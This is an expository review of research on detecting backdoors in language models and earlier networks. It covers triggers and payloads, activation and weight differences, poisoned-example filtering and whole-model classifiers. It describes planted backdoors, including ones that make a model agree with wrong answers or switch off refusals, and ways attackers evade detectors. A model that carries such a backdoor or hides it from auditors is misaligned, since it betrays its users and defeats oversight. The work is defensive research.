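# Whether dormant backdoors leave traces in a language model's activations on trigger-free inputs

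## What a dormant backdoor is and what would count as a trace

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On inputs without the trigger, called clean inputs, the backdoor is dormant and the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss it. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers, where a small visual patch could make a network mislabel a stop sign. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a detection programme called TrojAI in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain the concern behind it in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*: many organisations take their models from third parties, cannot check the training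 data, and would see nothing wrong in normal use. The open question is whether a dormant backdoor changes what happens inside the model even on clean inputs.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a harmless example, in which a small open model is fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, specialised data set) on questions about capital cities. The user often suggests an answer, for example by asking for the capital of Peru and adding that it might be Quito. In most training examples, the model's answer is correct whatever the user suggests, so here it would be "Lima". In one example out of eight, the prompt opens with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user's suggestion. After training, the phrase is the trigger and agreement with a wrong answer is the payload.

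A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which it produces the payload, which is close to 1.00 for Khilar's models. Its clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts it answers correctly, which is about 0.88 for the same models. A stealthy backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports that 59 of 75 backdoored models never produced the payload when each was run on 1,000 clean prompts, and none produced it more than five times.

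Triggers can be writing styles or topics as well as odd phrases. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists rare tokens, inserted sentences, character changes, writing styles and sentence structures, and the "sleeper agents" of 2024 reacted to the year given in the prompt. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, some of which react to the token "pls", some to Gen-Z slang, and some to any discussion of one famous person. When the trigger is a topic, ordinary text may contain it, so a sample of such text can't be assumed to be clean. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin trained a model to bring up whales whenever a prompt concerns classical music, a topic that also appears in the generic text on which they run their detection methods.

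### Activations, weights and the differences between them

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. For every token it carries a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. This way of describing the network goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In a typical layer the vector h grows by two terms:

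h′ = h + W_attn · a(h)

h_next = h′ + W_down · m(h′)

Here a(h) is what the attention mechanism gathers from this token and earlier ones, and m(h′) lists how strongly each of the layer's hidden units fires. The layer writes into the stream only through the matrices W_attn and W_down. Column j of W_down is the direction that hidden unit j adds when it fires. All the layer's other matrices take the stream as input.

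Fine-tuning changes these matrices, and full fine-tuning may change every entry. *LoRA* (2021) describes a technique that uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training pairs of small matrices beside them. The product of each pair is the update to one large matrix. If the pair has inner dimension 8, the update has rank at most 8, so it can change the large matrix's output along at most eight independent directions. The technique cut GPT-3's trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. The trained matrices are small enough that people can share them as a separate file, called a LoRA adapter.

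An auditor who holds both the suspect (the fine-tuned model under judgement) and its base model (the model before fine-tuning) can compare them in two ways. The weight difference is ΔW = W_suspect − W_base, matrix by matrix, and computing it requires no input at all. The activation difference is h_suspect(x) − h_base(x), the gap between the two residual-stream vectors on the same input x, at the same layer and token. Singular value decomposition connects the two. It splits a weight difference into a sum of simple pieces,

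ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

ordered by size. If m is the pattern of hidden activity that the matrix receives, piece i adds σᵢ(vᵢ·m)uᵢ to the stream. So vᵢ is an input pattern, uᵢ is the direction that the matrix writes when the pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the gain; uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular vectors. A piece can be large in the weights and still contribute nothing on a given input, because vᵢ·m is zero there.

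Both comparisons assume that the auditor has a trustworthy base model, and researchers disagree about how realistic that is. Petrowitsch and colleagues make this assumption because many published fine-tunes start from a public model. Hughes and colleagues reject it because the auditors they consider have only the suspect model's weights and a list of worrying behaviours.

### Four questions about backdoors

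Published detection results answer at least four different questions, and a good score on one says little about the others.

Someone trying to identify poisoned training examples has the training set, which contains unlabeled triggered inputs. TrojAI left this problem out of its initial scope because the buyer of a finished model rarely sees the training data.

Input-level detection is the use of a filter, while the model is running, to identify inputs that activate a backdoor. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random triggered input above a random clean one; 0.5 is chance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports values above 0.94 for its own method and for several methods that read activations, on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. These scores compare triggered and clean inputs within one model, so they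 show that the model's internals change when the trigger is present, which is expected because the output changes too. They don't show whether the model looked unusual before the trigger appeared.

Model-level detection means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor. A trace on clean inputs would matter most here, because the auditor has no triggered input to work with. AUROC here measures how well a detector separates poisoned models from clean ones, and *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) gives its range as 0.5 for no separation to 1.0 for perfect separation. TrojAI made AUROC the main metric after an earlier metric, cross-entropy, penalized detectors for badly calibrated probabilities even when they sorted the models correctly.

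The AUROC does not fix a threshold, though, and an auditor has to pick one. The false positive rate, which is the share of clean models that the detector flags, then matters. About half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI built contained a trojan, the programme's word for a backdoor. If the share on a public model hub were one in a thousand, a detector that caught every backdoor with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about ten clean models for each backdoored one. False positives were a problem in TrojAI even with trojans in about half the models. Reese and colleagues describe detectors that had often picked up ordinary misclassification errors.

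Finding the trigger that an attacker planted is much harder than finding an input that forces the payload. In the competition discussed in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), contestants knew the target outputs and searched for the matching triggers. The winning team's inputs produced the targets 98.7% of the time, but its recall of the planted triggers was only 0.167. Recovering a trigger and showing that it activates the payload also establishes that the model has a backdoor, but an auditor may have good grounds to distrust a model without knowing which phrase to try.

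### Why a difference in activations is weak evidence

Almost any fine-tune would change a model's activations on clean text, so an auditor can't infer a backdoor just because a suspect model's activations differ from its base model's. Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, made 45 ordinary fine-tunes from three base models, using legal, mathematical, medical, commonsense and coding data. They gave each fine-tune five generic prompts with no real task in them, took the final-layer vector at the last token, subtracted the base model's vector and averaged the differences. These averages clustered by training domain, with a silhouette score of 0.61 on a scale from −1 (misplaced items) to +1 (tight, well-separated clusters). The raw adapter weights scored slightly below zero. A medical fine-tune with no backdoor thus differs measurably from its base even on text unrelated to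 medicine.

Weight differences have a similar problem. Khilar took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model and scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each fine-tune's weight changes act on it. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.78, so most of what the measurement picked up came from the base model.

A trace, properly speaking, is a difference that is due to the backdoor, and studies offer three grades of evidence for one.

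The weakest is any shift at all. It shows that someone fine-tuned the model, which the auditor usually knew.

A stronger trace is a shift whose content reveals what the backdoor is about. Researchers can project a direction in the residual stream onto the vocabulary and read off the words that it promotes. If the shift in a suspect model promotes "whale" on text about tax law, the auditor has something to follow up. But models without a backdoor can also show readable shifts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models with narrow training, for example on false facts about baking cakes, and none of them has a triggered backdoor. Their average activation differences on the first few tokens of random web text still pointed to words such as "culinary". Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the effect, so a model without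 a readable shift could still have a backdoor. Auditors also have a harder task than experimenters who planted the backdoor themselves, because they have to notice the relevant word in a long list of candidates without knowing it in advance.

The strongest grade of trace is a shift that is absent from a matched control, a model with the same fine-tuning but without the payload. Hughes and colleagues build this control by leaving out the poisoned examples, so its training data never contains the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep every prompt, including those with the trigger, and replace only the payload with a normal answer. Their control is stricter because a model trained on "Quartz ledger:" hundreds of times may learn to register the phrase even if nothing follows from it. If the control was never trained on the phrase, this familiarity would be mistaken for a backdoor. The stricter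 control can also overturn a readable result. In one of Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoors, which switches off refusals, refusal words ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model.

These grades are not strictly ordered, since a shift could be missing from every control and still decode to gibberish. A single control is also weak evidence. Two training runs on identical data end up with somewhat different weights, and only repeated runs can separate the backdoor's effect from that noise. Experimenters can build a matched control because they have the poisoned training set, but the auditor of a downloaded model does not. The auditor's nearest substitute is a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base model, such as the five that Khilar uses to establish what is normal.

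### A unit that can stay silent

Could a backdoor leave clean activations entirely untouched? A single hidden unit is enough to see that it could. Let the fine-tune add one unit that reads the residual stream h along a direction v, compares the result with a threshold b, and writes along a direction u that produces the payload:

added vector = ReLU(v·h − b) u,

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Say that v·h equals 0.2 on clean inputs and 3 on triggered ones.

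With b = 1, a triggered input gives ReLU(2) = 2, and the unit adds 2u. A clean input gives ReLU(−0.8) = 0, so the activation difference on clean text is exactly zero, and testing more clean text would not change that. The backdoor still leaves a trace in the weights, because u now fills a column of the writing matrix. If nothing else in that matrix has changed, the difference between its old and new weights has rank one, and its top singular vector points along u.

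With b = 0.1, the unit adds 2.9u on triggered inputs and 0.1u on every clean one. This leak is about 3% of the full effect and may never alter an answer, so behavioural tests might not distinguish this model from the silent one. But the leak has the same direction on every clean input, so averaging over many texts preserves it while input-to-input variation cancels out. An auditor who decoded the average could read the payload from text that never contained the trigger.

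Many current models, however, replace ReLU with smooth functions that do not cut off at zero. One common choice, SiLU, turns the −0.8 above into about −0.25, so the unit would still produce a small output on clean inputs, in the direction opposite to the payload. A wide enough gap between clean and triggered inputs makes this output arbitrarily small. Clean inputs also vary, and a few may cross the threshold. The rare misfires in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* would be consistent with this. They cluster on 20 prompts, most of which ask the model to transform an input, such as a sentence to classify or a cipher to decode, and six of the prompts caused misfires in more than one model.

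Ordinary training doesn't aim at either threshold. Backdoor training sets usually include clean prompts with normal answers, which penalise a leak to the extent that it makes those answers less likely. A leak too faint to do this adds almost nothing to the training loss, so training does little to remove it. Whether real backdoors leak on clean prompts is therefore an empirical question. One of the whale models that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained has a fixed string as its trigger. It mentions whales on 94% of triggered prompts and on none of the clean ones. Yet when they ranked all tokens by how often fine-tuning had raised each token's score on generic text, "whale" came first. No whale word ranked high in the matched control.

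A backdoor may not need a component that activates only when the trigger is present. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that LoRA fine-tunes of the model Gemma 3 12B often amount to adding a vector along one fixed direction, whatever the text. They then trained such a vector for a backdoor task, in which the model should choose risky options when the trigger is present and safe ones otherwise. They added the vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that it picks up information from the trigger if there is one. When they restored the base model's attention queries at that token in all layers, the backdoor stopped working.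 At the point where the vector is added, this model's activations differ from the base model's by the same vector on clean inputs as on triggered ones.

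## Separating poisoned training examples by their activations, 2018 to 2023

The first methods that looked for backdoors in activations were meant for developers who train a model on data they did not collect. An attacker can add altered examples to that data, each with the trigger and a false label that the attacker chooses, called the target label. For example, an image of a stop sign with a sticker on it might be labeled "speed limit". Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, try to identify the altered examples by their activations so that the developer can delete them and retrain the model.

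Both methods start from the intuition that clean and poisoned examples should produce different activations even when the network gives them the same label. For example, the trained network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a poisoned stop sign as speed-limit signs, but it detects the features of a speed-limit sign in the first and those of a stop sign plus a sticker in the second.

### Activation clustering

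Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, first train a network on the untrusted data, poison included. They run every training example through it, keep the activations of the last hidden layer, and group these by label. For each label they then do the following:

1. Reduce each activation vector to 10 numbers by independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data. Clustering works badly in very high dimensions, where near and far points become hard to tell apart.
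2. Split the reduced vectors into two clusters with 2-means, an algorithm that places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, and moves the centres until the assignments settle.
3. Decide whether either cluster consists of poison.

2-means returns two clusters whether or not a class is poisoned, so the clusters need to be tested. One test is relative size, since clean classes tend to split fairly evenly and a poisoned class splits into a large clean part and a small poisoned one. A second is the silhouette score, which should be higher for a poisoned class. A third, slower test is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and see how it labels the excluded examples. For example, it classifies poisoned stop signs as stop signs, despite their false labels in the original training data.

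Clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class with a small pattern of inverted pixels, and the clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels instead sorted only 58.6% correctly. On traffic signs, the activation method made no errors at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. It also made none on film reviews, an early trial on text, in which they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews, labelled them negative, and made them 10% of the negative class.

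Telling from the clusters whether a class was poisoned was harder. Silhouette scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, and the class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with 30% poison and with none. When poisoned, that class split into clusters of 29% and 71%, almost the same as the 30% and 70% split in a clean class of handwritten fours. Only retraining distinguished poisoned from clean classes in every case.

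One plot in the paper shows the backdoored network's activations on clean positive reviews, the class that the attacker had not targeted. They form a single cluster. This is weak evidence that the backdoor does not change activations on clean inputs, because a trace that shifted all the reviews' activations in the same direction would move the cluster without splitting it.

### Spectral signatures

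Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. They also begin with a network trained on the poisoned data, and treat each label separately:

1. Take the representation R(xᵢ) of every example from a late layer and subtract the class average R̄.
2. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the direction along which the examples vary most.
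3. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)².
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and retrain from scratch.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 small training images each. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, equal to 5% or 10% of that class but about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. The triggers were a single coloured pixel or a small X or L. With 500 poisoned images, at most seven survived the removal step in any of 18 backdoors. With 250, at most one survived in 13 of the 18, but 57 survived in the worst case. After retraining, the network gave triggered images the target label about as often as a network trained without poisoned images did. Running the method directly on the pixels failed, so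 the separation depends on what the network has learned. Tran and colleagues suggest that training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger predicts the label so well.

They also prove a condition under which the score must work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, let μ_clean and μ_poison be the average representations of the two groups, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

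‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off on the distance from the overall mean along v separates the groups: less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones fall short of it. The required gap grows as poison becomes rarer. With σ² = 1, the squared gap must be at least 120 at 5% poison and 600 at 1%, or about 11 and 24 standard deviations.

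A small example shows the score at work. Suppose the clean points have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Another 5% of the points are poisoned and have the same spread, but they centre on 6 along one direction. The overall mean along that direction is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, and the variance is

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² ≈ 2.7.

The variance is still 1 in every other direction, so the top singular vector points along the direction that separates poisoned points from clean ones. A poisoned point scores on average (6 − 0.3)² + 1 ≈ 33.5, and a clean point scores 0.3² + 1 ≈ 1.09, about 30 times less. The squared gap here is 36, well below the 120 the condition requires. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the proof covers distributions of any shape. If both groups are bell-shaped, a cut-off at a distance of 3 from the mean misclassifies fewer than 1% of either.

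If the poisoned points are removed from the batch and the network is left unchanged, the variance is 1 in every direction. Chance alone then decides which direction has the largest sample variance, and no group of points has unusual scores. The algorithm would still discard 7.5% of the examples, all of them clean.

Tran and colleagues' measurements follow the same pattern. In one experiment, the poisoned images are planes labelled as birds. The two largest singular values are 1,613 and 1,207 with the planes in the batch, and 1,194 and 1,116 for the birds alone. In a second experiment, with cars labelled as cats, the largest value is 1,884 with the cars and 1,017 without them.

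Activation clustering and spectral signatures therefore need triggered examples in the data. As with input-level detection, their success is not evidence that a backdoor leaves a trace on clean inputs, nor would finding nothing in a clean batch be evidence against a trace. The spectral method first subtracts the class average, which removes whatever all the examples have in common. If a backdoor added the same small vector to the activations of every clean input, as the leaking hidden unit in the previous section does, this step would delete it. Finding such a leak requires comparing the model with another one, which neither method does.

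### Poison in low-variance directions

In one respect, the worked example was easier for the method than real data, because real clean points vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean points had a variance of 4 along a second direction, unrelated to the trigger. The top singular vector would follow that direction, because 4 exceeds the variance of 2.7 along the first, and the poisoned points would look ordinary along it. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that poison commonly lies in such low-variance directions, and that the spectral method then misses it.

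Hayase and colleagues whiten the data, rescaling every direction so that the clean examples have variance 1 in each. In the example, the variance of 4 shrinks to 1, the 2.7 stays, and the poisoned direction again has the largest variance. But the owner doesn't know which examples are clean, and computing the scaling from the whole batch would shrink the 2.7 to 1 as well, so the poisoned direction would no longer stand out. The method therefore uses robust estimators, which approximate the mean and covariance of the clean majority by repeatedly discarding the points that most distort the estimate. These estimators need many samples per dimension, and the representations have 4,096 dimensions with only 5,000 clean images in a class, so the method first projects the data onto a smaller number of leading directions.

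Hayase and colleagues also score examples differently. After whitening, an example's squared length counts all directions equally, which works poorly when the poison shows up in only a few of them. Its squared projection on the top direction ignores the other directions, so it works poorly when the poison shows up in many. Their score is a weighted combination in between, controlled by one parameter that they keep at the same value throughout.

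The three methods were compared on CIFAR-10, poisoned with images of trucks that had one altered pixel and the label "deer". Each method was allowed to remove 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned. The clustering method also had the advantage of an oracle that identified which of its two clusters held more poison.

| Poisoned images in the class | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
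|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |

With 125 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 63% of triggered test images. The spectral method then removed only clean images, and after retraining the backdoor worked on 83%. Much of SPECTRE's advantage comes from robust estimation. In a separate run with 125 poisoned images, whitening with a robust covariance estimate identified 124 of them, compared with 51 using the ordinary covariance.

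The spectral method did worse here than in Tran and colleagues' experiments at the same poison rate, and the choice of classes seems to matter a good deal. Across nine other pairs of source and target classes, each with 500 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the spectral method removed between 195 and 491 of the poisoned images, depending on the pair. SPECTRE removed at least 493 for every pair.

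SPECTRE can also identify the class that the attacker targeted. Hayase and colleagues run it on every class and pick the one with the highest average score. This identified the correct class in every test where the backdoor worked on more than a third of triggered images. It is a step towards judging the model as a whole, but the targeted class stands out because it contains triggered images. They acknowledge that needing the corrupted training set is a limitation.

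### Text and code

These methods suit image classifiers, which have a fixed list of labels to group examples by and an obvious late layer to read. A model that outputs a sequence of words has neither. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) adapted spectral signatures to networks that read the body of a program function and predict its name. The trigger was a piece of code that never runs, and the simplest payload was a fixed wrong name. They scored the whole training set together. One singular vector was often not enough, perhaps because a change to a program's structure shows up in many directions at once. They therefore used the top ten and scored each example by the length of its projection onto them.

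The results depended heavily on which activations were examined, so a failure to detect poisoned examples at one layer is little evidence about the rest of the network. In a recurrent model of Java code, with 1% of the training set poisoned, the encoder's final state revealed 99.6% of the poisoned examples, while the vectors that the decoder's attention gathers as it generates the name revealed none. In a second model, which reads code as paths through a syntax tree, the attention vectors worked better, revealing 96.9% at a 5% poison rate, compared with 17.6% for the encoder's output. When the trigger varied from example to example and the poison rate was 1%, detection from either set of activations in the Java model failed almost completely.

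Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, tested both founding methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, on a poisoned version of GPT-2 that completes program code and recommends insecure settings. They gave the defender access to the attacker's poisoned files, which is an unrealistic advantage. Across four backdoors, activation clustering caught 73% to 92% of poisoned files but also flagged 41% to 81% of clean ones. Spectral signatures caught 43% to 83% of poisoned files and flagged 49% to 90% of clean ones. A defender who deleted every flagged file would lose much of the legitimate training data and still leave some poisoned files in place.

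On a code-search model in *CoProtector* (2021), at least 36.8% of the examples that either method discarded were clean. The false positive rate was higher at low poison rates, exceeding 89.4% when less than 1% of the data was poisoned.

Text classifiers gave clearer separation. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) reports that poisoned and clean inputs are separated in the intermediate layers of backdoored pre-trained language models, under a wide range of existing attacks. Its detector, DAN, measures how far an input's features are from those of known clean examples, scaled by how much the clean examples vary, and combines these distances over all intermediate layers. DAN filters incoming text, so it needs no poisoned training set, but it can detect a backdoor only when a triggered input arrives. CUBE, another defence from 2022, is closer to activation clustering. *Backdoor Token Unlearning*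 (2025) says that CUBE maps the training texts into an embedding space, reduces the dimension and clusters them to find poisoned examples.

### The assumption that poison separates

All these methods assume that triggered and clean examples occupy different regions of some activation space, which *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls latent separability. This assumption held for many of the attacks researchers tried, but it may not hold against an attacker who anticipates the test.

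Attackers who take no such precautions can also escape detection. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) found activation clustering inadequate against some kinds of backdoor and proposed replacing it with a more elaborate statistical analysis of the representations. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean examples separate poorly in feature space when the trigger is as subtle as a single altered pixel.

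Spectral signatures and activation clustering have performed poorly in later re-tests. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applied spectral signatures to three code models whose poisoned training examples contained no explicit trigger. In the best case, with 20% of the data poisoned, half of the flagged examples were poisoned, and the method missed roughly three quarters of the poisoned examples. It also flagged about a tenth of the data when none was poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) re-tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. Clustering found none of the poisoned images, and the spectral score had an AUROC of 0.545, barely above chance. The paper links the clustering failure to a fixed cut-off on the size of the smaller cluster but does not explain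 the spectral one.

The number of triggered examples also matters, because a few of them hardly change the directions in which a large batch varies. In *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), the leading principal components for one poisoned chat model separated triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were ten.

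## Classifying whole models from labelled collections, 2019 to 2026

Someone who downloads a finished model does not have the training data to search for poisoned examples. In 2019, researchers began classifying whole models instead. They train a collection of models, plant backdoors in some of them, label each model as clean or poisoned, and fit a classifier that predicts the labels of models outside the collection. This method, called model-level detection, requires no knowledge of the suspect model's trigger, but the collection must resemble the models that the auditor will later judge.

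The classifier needs a list of numbers for each model. The earliest methods took these numbers from the model's outputs on a few chosen inputs, and most later ones took them from its weights. Neither kind uses activations on ordinary text, so both provide only indirect evidence about traces on clean inputs.

### Outputs on tuned queries

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, used outputs. Meta neural analysis means training a classifier whose examples are neural networks. Their method has four steps:

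1. Train 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks, called shadow models, on a small data set for the suspect's task. Each backdoored network gets a randomly drawn trigger, target label and poisoning rate.
2. Feed the same ten inputs, called queries, to every shadow model and join its answers into one list. For a task with ten classes, the list has 100 numbers.
3. Train a small network, the meta-classifier, to predict from this list whether a shadow model has a backdoor. Adjust the queries by gradient descent at the same time, so that they become inputs on which the two groups differ.
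4. Feed the finished queries to the suspect and let the meta-classifier judge its answers.

The shadow models can be much less accurate than the models under test. On CIFAR-10 they classified 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the models under test. The average AUROC across image, speech, electricity-use and film-review tasks was still above 0.97, with film reviews the lowest at 0.89. The clean models in these tests were trained on the same data as the backdoored ones, without the poison. The method also worked on some kinds of backdoor that were missing from the collection, such as one that shifts every class to the next instead of sending all triggered inputs to a single target. When the model under test had an architecture missing from the collection, the AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90.

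The tuned queries contain no known trigger, but they are not ordinary clean inputs either. Each starts as random noise and is adjusted to separate the two groups of shadow models. Since the groups differ most on triggered inputs, a tuned query may come to resemble a blend of triggers. For film reviews, the queries are vectors fed in at the network's embedding layer, and they need not correspond to any words. A variant with untuned random queries gives better evidence about traces, because those queries are not pushed towards a trigger. Xu and colleagues report that this variant works fairly well but less reliably, which they attribute to backdoored and clean models behaving alike on most inputs.

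In 2019, Kolouri and colleagues also proposed universal litmus patterns, which apply the same idea to image classifiers. They optimise a small set of artificial images together with a classifier that reads a network's outputs on them. If this classifier succeeds, it again shows that backdoored networks respond differently to synthetic images, which is a weaker finding than a different response to photographs.

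Training on labelled backdoors matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues also trained a version on clean models alone, which flags any model that looks unlike them. Its AUROC was nearly 1.00 on one electricity task but no better than chance on film reviews and on one of the handwritten-digit tasks, so this difference was not a dependable sign of a backdoor.

An attacker who knows the queries and the meta-classifier can evade detection every time, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success. Xu and colleagues countered this by drawing a new random meta-classifier and retuning the queries for it, so the attacker cannot know either in advance. The AUROC against such attackers was then 0.76 to 0.97, depending on the task.

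### Weight statistics in the TrojAI programme

The collection of shadow models for handwritten digits took about 14 hours to train, at 12 seconds per model. Few auditors could train thousands of larger shadow models, and TrojAI's large public collections filled part of this gap. NIST, the US standards institute that hosted the programme's leaderboard, published sets such as one of 288 classifiers of invented traffic signs, half of them poisoned.

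Reese and colleagues sort the programme's main detectors into two families, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Trigger inversion runs the model to search for an input that makes it misbehave. Weight analysis computes statistics of the model's parameters and needs no inputs.

One team trained a classifier on statistics of each model's weight matrices. In seven rounds of the competition, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99. It scored 0.95 on language models of the kind then in use and 0.75 on object detectors. Results depended heavily on the collection even within the malware rounds, where the same approach scored 0.99 in the first two and 0.72 in the third. A few confident mistakes raised its cross-entropy in that third round to 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a probability of 50%.

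Weight classifiers must allow for the fact that very different-looking weights can compute the same function. If two hidden units in a layer swap places, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's outputs stay the same, but many entries in its weight matrices change. A classifier that relied on particular entries would fail. Networks trained from different random starting points differ in this way by accident, and Reese and colleagues note that an attacker could easily reorder the units on purpose. Norms and singular values do not depend on the order of the units. To use richer features than these, another TrojAI team built classifiers whose output stays the same under any reordering.

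The problem is smaller when all the models start from one base model, because fine-tuning seldom reorders anything. Position j then means the same thing in every fine-tune. The linear classifiers in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* exploit this kind of correspondence. As Khilar describes them, they work on the weights that remain after subtracting those of a reference model. Such a classifier computes

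score = c₁(w₁ − w₁,ref) + c₂(w₂ − w₂,ref) + … ,

with coefficients c learned from the labelled collection. The work also carries a warning that Khilar repeats: a model with spare capacity may hide the poisoning so well that weight analysis fails altogether.

TrojAI's final report reaches a similar conclusion from the competition as a whole. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models with a reference set, but it weakened considerably on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that backdoors are easier to hide in a large network because many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor, while a small network needs bigger, more visible changes. In a test with a fixed data set and trigger type, detection became less accurate as the models grew. They are cautious about the cause, however, because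 a larger model also yields more statistics, so a classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid fitting noise, and the architectures compared differed in more than size.

### Five statistics for each attention matrix

LoRA adapters made large collections practical again because each adapter takes little compute to train. An adapter is already a weight difference, so there is no reference model to subtract. PEFTGuard (2025) trains a classifier on the adapter's parameters. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) replaces the parameters with 20 summary numbers.

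Their standard adapters have rank 16 and modify the four attention matrices of a single layer, the 21st. Three of these matrices compute the queries, keys and values that decide which earlier tokens to read and what to take from them, and the fourth writes the result back into the residual stream. For each weight difference ΔW, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ₁₆, the detector computes:

- the largest singular value, σ₁;
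- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which measures the overall size of the update;
- the concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …);
- the entropy, −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ, where πᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values;
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

Concentration and entropy can distinguish updates that have the same norm. For example, an update with singular values 8, 1 and 1 and another with 5, 5 and 4 both have a norm of √66, about 8.1. The first has a concentration of 0.80 and an entropy of 0.64, and the second has 0.36 and 1.09. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoor to look more like the first, because a simple rule from trigger to response could fit into one strong direction.

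The detector was a logistic regression, trained separately for each of three model families on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It multiplied each of the 20 standardised numbers by a learned coefficient, added up the results, and converted the sum into a score between 0 and 1. With a cut-off fixed before testing, it correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones for each of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B.

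No single statistic achieved this. The norm alone, averaged over the four matrices, had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.61. Kurtosis reached 0.98 on Llama, concentration was best on Qwen, and entropy was best on Gemma. The coefficients also differed between families, so an auditor would need a new labelled collection for each base model. The classifier also detected adapters with 1% of their training data poisoned, where the payload word could rarely be read from the update's top direction.

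### One norm statistic, at two model sizes

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, separated clean from poisoned adapters by how much the size of their weight updates varies across matrices. The adapters modify Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which labels prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, meaning attempts to smuggle instructions into an AI system. The poisoned adapters make it label an injection "benign" when the prompt contains the trigger, a citation of a technical standard. Each adapter updates all seven large matrices in each of 28 layers, 196 in total. Lelle divides the Frobenius norm of each update by √(rows × columns), so that matrices of different shapes are comparable, and uses the standard deviation of the 196 results as the detector's score.

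The score ranged from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ for four clean adapters and from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ for 30 poisoned ones. The groups do not overlap, so the AUROC is 1.000, but the gap between them is only about 1% of the score.

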